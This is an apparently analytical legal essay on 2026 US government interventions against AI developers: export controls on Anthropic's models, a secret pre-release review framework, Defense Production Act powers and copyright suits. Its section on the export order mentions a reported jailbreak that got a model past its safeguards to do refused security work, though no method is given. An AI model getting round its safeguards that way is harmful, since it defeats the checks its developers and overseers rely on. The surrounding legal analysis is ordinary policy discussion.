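Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain which uses he meant or what evidence he had.

Anthropic believed that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found one that made Fable 5 do security work it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made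 a similar point in an open letter.

Most of the administration's account came from unnamed officials. One told Politico that officials had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had turned to export controls only when that failed. Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts could be true if officials approved the model and changed their minds when they learned of the jailbreak.

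The stated reason does not fit the order very well, because an American criminal, whom the license requirement did not cover, could use the same jailbreak. A worldwide restriction makes some sense, since a foreign intelligence service could use an account in a friendly country. Even so, Commerce probably chose export controls mainly because it could impose them within hours.

### How the order ended

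On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5, without a license, to certain "trusted partners" and to foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organizations.

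Anthropic's promises therefore outlasted the license requirement. Commerce gained a role in the release of future models through negotiation, which it might not have had the power to demand. It published no explanation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, although it publishes one for many export restrictions. The next developer cannot tell which standard Fable 5 failed or which of Anthropic's promises persuaded Lutnick.

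### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzed in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act, lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

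Both provisions depend on an export or a similar transfer. The plainest kind of export is an item that leaves the country, but the regulations also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Commerce therefore had a reasonable argument that this rule covered foreign employees who work directly with a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), because someone who has the weights and the model's design has the whole model.

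An ordinary customer never receives the model's weights. The customer sends a prompt to Anthropic's computers, which run the model and return an answer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks it.

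Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers copy its models this way. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised the possibility that a model's answers are controlled technology when they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory would not support this order, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled items.

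Section 4817 allows Commerce to act by informing a company directly only for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right if an earlier review had already covered such models. Otherwise the order's main statutory basis looks weak, at least as applied to customers who only sent prompts.

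### How far courts can review export orders

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, however, the APA's provisions on judicial review and its requirements for public notice and comment generally do not apply to actions under the Export Control Reform Act.

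A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside their powers. *Ultra vires* claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile maker challenged Commerce's decision to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor in China. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had to show a violation of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and that it was unlikely to do so. Anthropic would have faced the same test. Whether a prompt and its answer amount to an export is open to argument, and an agency's action will usually survive this test if its mistake is arguable.

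The constitutional arguments were better. Anthropic could have claimed, as it did over the supply-chain designations, that it had no notice or chance to respond. Commerce would have answered that the danger was urgent.

Anthropic complied instead of suing. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, and Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks. Even a preliminary ruling in a lawsuit might have taken longer.

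### What customers could claim

One customer did sue the government: Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use the model, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute, and that the model counted as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from sanctions under the emergency-powers statute that Carter used against Iran.

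Commerce lifted the controls a week later. That probably made Legion's request moot, because the court had nothing left to stop. A court can still hear a moot dispute if the same thing is likely to happen to the plaintiff again and would end before a lawsuit could be decided. A nineteen-day shutdown might be short enough, but Legion would also have to show that Commerce was likely to repeat it.

Anthropic would have a well-established defense if a customer sued it for breach of contract, because contract law usually excuses a seller when a government order makes performance impracticable. Many commercial contracts contain a clause to the same effect. Americans would have a stronger case than most customers facing this defense, because the order did not cover them. Anthropic could reply that it had no reliable way to separate them from foreign users by the deadline, which is a good explanation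 for the first few days but a weaker one for the third week. Any award would probably be small, perhaps a refund for the days without service, because software contracts often exclude claims for lost business.

Customers would have even less chance of getting money from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate at a low price and lost the benefit when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it. Fable 5's customers would have a harder case than Omnia, since Commerce did not take the model for its own use.

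### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach to advanced models. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers and to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

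Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The public may wait longer, since the 30-day limit applies only to the period before partners receive the model. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

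Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that Trump could not have created such a requirement without a statute. But section 3(c) applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority that other laws give agencies. Lutnick could therefore impose a license requirement under the export statute without violating the order's text.

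The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The order sets no penalty for declining, but after June 12 developers had reason to think Commerce might act against a model it distrusted.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. It made the change in consultation with two White House offices, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which cites Politico.

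OpenAI said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the ...", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

OpenAI acted on a request, so it would have a weaker excuse than Anthropic for missing a release date promised to a customer. Contract law more readily excuses a seller who must obey the government than one who chooses to cooperate. Few customers would have had such a promise, however, so most probably had to wait without gaining a legal claim.

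### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) and makes the argument at length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but he argues that the government now sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public gets access. In his view, the shutdown of Fable 5 was an implicit threat to every other developer. He also warns that officials could secretly favor a friendly company, or give one political party a new model before an election.

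Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June 2 order in practice created an involuntary preapproval regime.

The administration answers that the framework is voluntary, and that Commerce acted against specific models over a specific danger after talks with the company failed. Commerce lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

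His description is accurate about the effect on developers, but less so about the law. Under a licensing system, nobody may release a product without permission. Anthropic needed such permission only from June 12 to June 30, and only for foreign users. Since then, no known rule has required a developer to get approval. But Commerce could send another letter, and a court would be unlikely to stop it in time. A company with a valuable model to launch would usually lose less by cooperating.

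The informal system is in one respect harsher than licensing, because a licensed company normally knows the standard it has met and can contest a revocation. If the account from Anthropic's side is correct, officials approved Fable 5 and then forced it offline three days after its release, under a standard they never published. Conner's argument would be stronger if the government had punished a developer for refusing to join the framework. No such case has become public, but the government has kept most of the relevant records secret.

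### The framework that officials will not release

On August 3 a White House official said that agencies had finished the framework but would not disclose it. The official reportedly added that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies.

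The government first released 132 pages, which revealed almost nothing, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On October 30 the government refused to hand over any of the 30 records it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) recount. It did provide an index describing them:

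- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft executive order from May is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI developers between June 25 and September 17. They name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified records. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document later or the official was mistaken. The index also suggests that agencies have no separate legal memorandum explaining where their authority comes from, though the search may have missed records.

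### Counting overrides that leave no public record

A count of overrides based on lawsuits in public court dockets would have missed both June interventions if Anthropic and OpenAI had kept quiet. Anthropic announced the export order partly because it had to explain why its product was no longer available. A developer that had not yet released its model could receive a similar letter and shelve the model without disclosing the order.

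The available records don't show whether the 28 messages reflect 28 occasions when officials overruled a developer's choice of customers or routine approvals of lists the developers had drawn up. Routine approval is just as possible, since the government says it derived the names from customer lists that companies submitted. The index covers only partners who were cleared, so it doesn't show how many officials turned down. It also lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share software vulnerabilities.

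The known cases therefore overrepresent disputes in which a company fought back or a product disappeared from public view, and they probably undercount quiet compliance. Researchers cannot correct for this by assuming that many cases are hidden, because there would also be no other public reports if officials had made no other requests.

Secrecy also limits what anyone can do about an override. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify", and that a company left out of the trusted partners cannot find out why. Congress has often guarded against this by requiring reports to its committees on the surveillance immunity and on military supply-chain exclusions, and to Congress itself on exemptions from the rules for hazardous air pollutants. Executive Order 14409 contains no such requirement for the release framework.

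Officials could disclose more without revealing how they test models. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have long published the encryption strength or computing performance that triggers a control, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. If officials published a threshold for AI models, developers would know when to expect a review, but the threshold would not show how often officials had asked a company to hold a model back or which customers they had refused.

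## The Defense Production Act as a command and as a shield against suits

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from serving its customers. By contrast, Section 101 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company serve the government, if necessary ahead of customers who signed first. Section 707 protects a company that obeys from many of the claims its other customers might bring.

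Congress passed the Act for the Korean War, and officials still use it routinely. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a guide for contractors from the law firm Haynes Boone, cites a government count of more than 2.5 million rated (defense-priority) contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. Most were presumably ordinary purchases of products the seller already made.

### How a rated order moves ahead of other customers

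Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept a defense contract and to perform it before its other contracts. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets how much. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers.

Presidents have delegated these powers to several departments, and the Commerce Department's rules govern most orders for industrial goods and services. An order works like this:

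1. An agency places an order with a delivery date and a rating, either DO or DX. DX, which the government keeps for its most urgent programs, outranks DO, and both outrank ordinary commercial orders.
2. The company must accept the order unless one of the exceptions in the rules applies.
3. The company schedules its work to meet the delivery date. It has to postpone other customers only if it cannot meet the date otherwise.
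4. The company places rated orders with its own suppliers, who then have the same duties.

Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 AI chips to rent out in April, and a bank has reserved 8,000 of them. The Army then places a rated order for 5,000 chips for the same month, and the provider cannot find spare capacity elsewhere. It has to fill the Army's order, which leaves the bank 3,000 chips short. If the bank rents replacements at an extra $2 per chip per hour, the shortfall costs it $4.32 million over the month's 720 hours. Normally the bank could recover that money from the provider for breach of contract, but Section 707 bars the claim.

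A company that willfully disobeys an order under the Act commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to matter to a large AI developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court would risk contempt fines that a judge could keep raising.

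The power does not cover employment contracts, so officials could not use it to stop a company's engineers from quitting. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

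### Three things the Pentagon could have demanded from Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act in February 2026, when Anthropic would not drop its last two usage restrictions. The day after the threat, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality of using the Act depended on exactly what the government demanded.

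The easiest demand to defend would have been for Claude as Anthropic already sold it. The government's order would have taken priority over other customers' orders, as its orders for software and computing services regularly do. The Pentagon already had Claude on those terms, so such an order would have been useful only if Anthropic had tried to end the Pentagon's access or had run short of capacity.

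Hegseth probably wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, which is harder to compel. The government could argue that this was the same product, since the model itself would not change. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was one of those terms, or that Claude without the policy was a service it did not offer to anyone.

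Anthropic had already loosened its policy a great deal for the military, so the government could argue that its terms were negotiable, not regularly established. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of that language arguably favored the government.

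A judge might still hesitate to read the Act so broadly. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch can claim a power of vast importance, and the Court had just used it against President Trump's emergency tariffs. Congress clearly meant the Act to let presidents direct industry, but it is less clear that a power to ration a scarce service includes a power to rewrite the seller's rules on how a buyer may use it.

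A demand to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would have been the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The rules let a company refuse to supply an item or service it does not already provide, unless Commerce directs otherwise. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has noted that some agencies think the Act lets them compel new products, but he argued that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that. The government's best argument is that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology.

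Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) added a technical objection in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*. They argued that safety training affects how the whole model behaves, so removing it would produce a different system that could behave unpredictably in decisions about targets or surveillance.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused because the government was asking for power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The government would have a stronger case against Anthropic because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, whereas the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders. But the courts have not settled whether a developer expresses its own views when it decides how a model should behave, so forced retraining would also raise a free-speech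 question.

An order to drop the contract terms would not have solved the Pentagon's practical problem, because Claude's refusals came from its training. Only retraining would have removed them, and an order to retrain Claude was the kind a court was least likely to allow.

In 2023, President Joe Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. Trump later rescinded that order, but Biden's use of the Act still makes it a little harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that Biden had exceeded the Act, because Congress meant it to secure supplies of critical goods and not to regulate AI. On her reading, the Pentagon could probably still buy computing power ahead of other customers but would have trouble ordering a developer to redesign a model.

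Hegseth did not carry out the threat and instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the military needed Claude so badly that it had to compel the company to provide it. Baker has observed that the government can often get what it wants just by having the power. Other leading developers reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Anthropic refused despite the threat.

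### What section 707 protects

Under section 707, no one is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act. The protection holds even if a court later rules the order invalid, according to the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*. A developer that doubted an order's validity could therefore obey it under protest and immediately ask a court to block it, and winning would not expose the developer to claims from customers it had failed to supply.

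*Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976) is the leading case on late deliveries. Eastern had ordered passenger jets from the Douglas Aircraft Company, which delivered about 90 of them late during the Vietnam War. Douglas blamed the military's demand for engines and parts. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but the Fifth Circuit threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. Officials had often asked suppliers to put military work first without issuing formal ratings, and the court held that section 707 could excuse delays caused by these informal requests too. Douglas still had to prove that military priorities, not its own production problems, had caused the delays.

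A company could read the ruling on informal requests too broadly. The requests in *Eastern* served a priority program that officials ran under the Act. Nobody appears to have invoked the Act when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so section 707 would probably not have protected OpenAI from a customer's suit.

The need to prove causation also limits the cloud provider's defense in the earlier example. The bank was 3,000 chips short because of the Army's order. If the provider had then sold 2,000 of the remaining chips to a higher bidder, the bank could still sue over those 2,000, because the provider could have obeyed the Army and delivered them to the bank.

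Section 707 gives a company immunity, which bars the claim against it, rather than indemnity, under which the claim would survive and the government would pay. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). Hercules and the Wm. T. Thompson Company had made Agent Orange, a herbicide American forces sprayed in Vietnam, under government contracts. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules paid almost $19 million of that and Thompson about $3 million, and both asked the government to reimburse them.

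Thompson argued that section 707 showed Congress meant to spare companies any loss from obeying orders under the Act. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a majority of six, replied that the statute "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". It gave companies a defense against suits but did not promise that the government would reimburse them if they lost or settled.

A company with only immunity has to fight a lawsuit until a judge accepts the defense. If it settles early to avoid a trial, as the makers of Agent Orange did, it pays the settlement itself, whereas an indemnified company can settle and bill the government.

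Section 707 also does not, on its face, prevent a judge from issuing an injunction, because an order to stop doing something is neither damages nor a penalty.

### Meatpacking plants in the pandemic

In April 2020, as COVID-19 spread through slaughterhouses and some of them closed, President Trump signed an order under the Act on meat and poultry plants. He told reporters that it would solve the companies' liability problems. Mehra says Trump directed the plants to stay open, and argues that he went beyond the Act because a shortage in one part of a varied food industry did not threaten national defense. But in the order itself, Trump delegated his section 101 powers to the secretary of agriculture and told him to take appropriate action to keep plants operating in line with federal health guidance.

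Families of workers who died sued the meat company Tyson Foods in state courts, alleging that it had kept plants running without protecting its workers. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had been acting under federal direction. Two appeals courts rejected this argument, the Eighth Circuit in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), over a plant in Iowa, and the Fifth Circuit in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), over plants in Texas.

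The Iowa families' claims concerned events before Trump signed the order, so Tyson could not have been obeying it. In the Texas case, the Fifth Circuit found that officials had strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never ordered it to.

These rulings settled which courts would hear the cases, but not whether section 707 protected Tyson. Their reasoning would still make that defense very hard to win, because a company that chose to stay open with the government's encouragement was not complying with an order. Tyson could cite *Eastern*, where the Fifth Circuit accepted informal requests. In that case, though, officials wanted Douglas to deliver particular military goods first, while Tyson had only general statements that its industry was essential.

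AI companies should not expect more from similar statements. If a president called frontier AI critical infrastructure and told the commerce secretary to keep data centers running, that alone would not be an order to any company.

### The glyphosate order

Trump tried a more explicit form of protection in February 2026. *Executive Order 14387* (Federal Register, 2026) covers glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, and elemental phosphorus, which manufacturers use to make glyphosate as well as smoke and incendiary munitions. Trump found that a single domestic company made both, that it could not meet the country's needs, and that losing it would gravely threaten national security. That company is Monsanto, owned by the German firm Bayer. Tens of thousands of people have claimed that Roundup gave them cancer.

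Section 3 states that the order "confers all immunity provided for in section 707 of the Act", and requires domestic producers to comply with the order under the Agriculture Department's priority rules. In section 2, Trump delegated his section 101 powers over both chemicals to the agriculture secretary and told her to ensure that none of her orders put a domestic producer's "corporate viability" at risk.

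Farm Policy News' *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production* (2026) carried a report that the order "grants legal immunity to domestic producers that comply with federal directives". That is accurate, but the compliance condition is the most important part. A president cannot enlarge a statute by order, so the phrase "all immunity provided for" adds nothing to what Congress gave, and Monsanto would have had the same protection without section 3 of the order.

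By its terms, the order should have little effect on the suits that were pending when Trump signed it. Those plaintiffs used Roundup before February 2026, and most accuse Monsanto of failing to warn them about cancer. Monsanto could not have left out a warning to comply with an order that did not yet exist.

The question is closer for someone who first used Roundup after the order. Monsanto could argue that it made the product because the president required it to, and the words "directly or indirectly" lend that argument some support. The plaintiff would answer that the order requires production but does not forbid a warning, so Monsanto could have obeyed it and still warned customers. Monsanto's defense would be stronger if the agriculture secretary ordered a specific quantity, and stronger still if she specified the label.

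### Could the Act shield a data center?

A president could sign a similar order for AI. The Pentagon could then place a rated order with xAI for the government's version of Grok, and xAI could invoke section 707 as a defense to the NAACP's suit over the company's gas turbines in Southaven.

The text would help xAI because the section covers "penalties" as well as damages, and the NAACP is seeking civil penalties. But xAI would have to show that it ran turbines without permits because of the order. It has other data centers, and it could have obtained permits, bought power from the grid or installed better pollution controls. The order could not excuse anything xAI did before it took effect, and the NAACP could still ask for an injunction.

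Officials might do better with an order for the electricity itself. Congress added energy production to the Act's definition of national defense in 1980, as Mehra recounts, so a program to power military computing would probably qualify. A judge would still have to decide whether Congress meant a law about which customers come first to excuse a company from pollution law. Congress put separate national-security exemptions, with their own conditions, in the Clean Air Act, which suggests that it did not intend this.

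Some people also want to extend the Act to cover licensing copyrighted works for AI training, which would affect authors and publishers instead of neighbors.

### The December 11 deadline

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Recent renewals have been short. The annual defense policy law of December 2025 moved the sunset from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The next extension, in a stopgap spending law, added only ten weeks, to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump signed that law on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

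By December 5 Congress had not renewed the Act again. Negotiators were working on another stopgap that would run into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify*, and the main obstacle was a dispute over limits on military action against Iran. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26* reported that Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, said on December 5 that an extension into March was likely. The new stopgap would probably extend the Act to the same date, since the last one did, but Congress has to include a clause for this in the stopgap or in another bill.

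If the Act lapses, agencies will not be able to issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. Companies will still have to perform the rated contracts they already hold, and agencies could arguably keep placing orders under umbrella contracts that already carry a rating. Section 707 has no sunset, so a cloud provider that displaced the bank in April would keep its defense if the Act expired in May. After a lapse, however, officials could not create much new protection, because they could issue few new orders.

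Congress is also considering a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 to send it to the full House, but as of August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The House bill would limit the priority power to addressing a national emergency or natural disaster that the president has declared, or a public health emergency that the health secretary has determined. If that had been the law in February, Hegseth would have needed a declared emergency to support any order to Anthropic. That would have been a minor obstacle, because a president can declare a national emergency by proclamation.

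Another clause in the bill, which could matter more to companies that build data centers, would let the president waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up permits for infrastructure needed to produce critical technologies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not specify which permit requirements the president could waive. A developer might argue that a data center for training AI models and the power plant beside it both qualify. But the clause covers regulations, and the Clean Air Act itself requires permits for major new sources of pollution. A president could use the clause to simplify or shorten the permit process, but a neighbor could still sue a company that built without a permit the statute requires.

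## Copyright and corporate suits against AI developers

Copyright owners have brought some of the largest civil claims against frontier AI developers. Developers copy millions of books and articles to train their models, usually without permission, and US law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages without proving any loss. National security has not displaced any of these claims, but the Justice Department argued in September 2026 that it was one reason to rule for the developers. A year earlier, a former intelligence official had proposed that the president step in under the Defense Production Act.

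### What Anthropic paid in *Bartz*

Andrea Bartz, a novelist, and two other authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco in 2024 for training Claude on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training itself was fair use, the doctrine that excuses some copying without the owner's permission. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and Alsup held that fair use did not excuse that. Two months later, facing a trial over the downloads, the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

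The Copyright Act lets an owner choose statutory damages, an amount per work within fixed limits, instead of proving an actual loss. The settlement covers 482,460 works, because the class included only books whose owners had registered them in time. Multiplying that number by the statutory amounts shows what Anthropic risked at trial:

| Amount per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
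|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for an innocent infringer | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages and 2 percent of the maximum. Authors and publishers will share less than $3,100 a book because lawyers' fees and costs come out of the fund first.

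On July 20, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín found the settlement's terms fair in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), largely because the authors could have lost at trial and more litigation would have been slow and expensive. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed. The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, but kept any claims over Claude's outputs and over the company's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. Anthropic will therefore need licenses or a successful fair-use defense for its later models.

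Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million a month before it settled a copyright suit for more than seven times that amount. The government did not ask the court to take the company's defense work into account. It first filed in a copyright case over AI training more than a year later, according to a French-language Reuters report on Boursorama, *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier déposé par le ministère*.

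### Ross Intelligence's appeal to national security

The first federal appeals ruling on AI training and fair use came in the case of Ross Intelligence, a legal-research startup that was never a frontier developer and has since closed. Ross repeatedly raised national security in the case.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross's contractors used thousands of headnotes to write roughly 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with passages from opinions. Ross trained a search tool on the memos and advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices. A trial judge held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

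In its opening brief to the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, Ross urged the judges to heed "the rapidly evolving national security interests at stake" in AI (IPWatchdog, *Amici Back AI Company’s Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment*, 2025). In March 2026 it sent the court a letter about Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon, arguing that a finding of fair use was "paramount" to national security because the government relied heavily on AI models (Bloomberg Law, *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case*, 2026). In September it sent the judges the Justice Department's filing in the OpenAI litigation (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States’ Statement of Interest*, 2026). Thomson Reuters answered that the filing did not help Ross (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*).

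The court ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though she acknowledged that it appeared to concern the future of legal AI. She applied Congress's four fair use factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Only the second favored Ross. Its tool served nearly the same purpose as Westlaw, and it could have trained on the court opinions themselves, which are free to copy. Its copying also damaged a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

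The Third Circuit addressed the government's views in a footnote. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the judges found the Justice Department's concerns inapplicable because the department was defending models that write original text, while Ross's tool could only return passages from existing opinions. The court therefore did not decide how much weight to give national security when the defendant is a company like OpenAI.

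### The Justice Department's statement in the OpenAI litigation

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen such cases have been before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan since April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial.

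On September 1 the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). Under 28 U.S.C. § 517, the department can give a court its views in a case the government is not a party to, without asking permission. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) compares the statement to a friend-of-the-court brief. Sag, a law professor who agrees with most of the department's legal argument, calls the filing a huge victory for the AI industry but adds that the judge is free to ignore it. In the xAI pollution case, by contrast, the department joined the lawsuit and tried to end it.

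The department's lawyers argued near the beginning of the filing that legal rules that make it much harder to build an AI industry "threaten national security" and help adversaries who do not face the same rules. But most of the filing is ordinary copyright argument. The lawyers said that training uses a text to learn statistical patterns in language and shows none of it to the public, so it does not replace the original. They also criticized the theory, suggested by a judge in another case, that AI harms authors by flooding the market with competing works.

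National security could enter the fair-use test through the fourth factor, market harm. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges weighing that factor may also consider the public benefits of the copying. The department relied on that passage and gave the example that a model could help security officials draw inferences from the facts in *Times* articles. But the Court was chiefly interested in benefits related to copyright's purpose of encouraging new expression, so better intelligence analysis might count for little.

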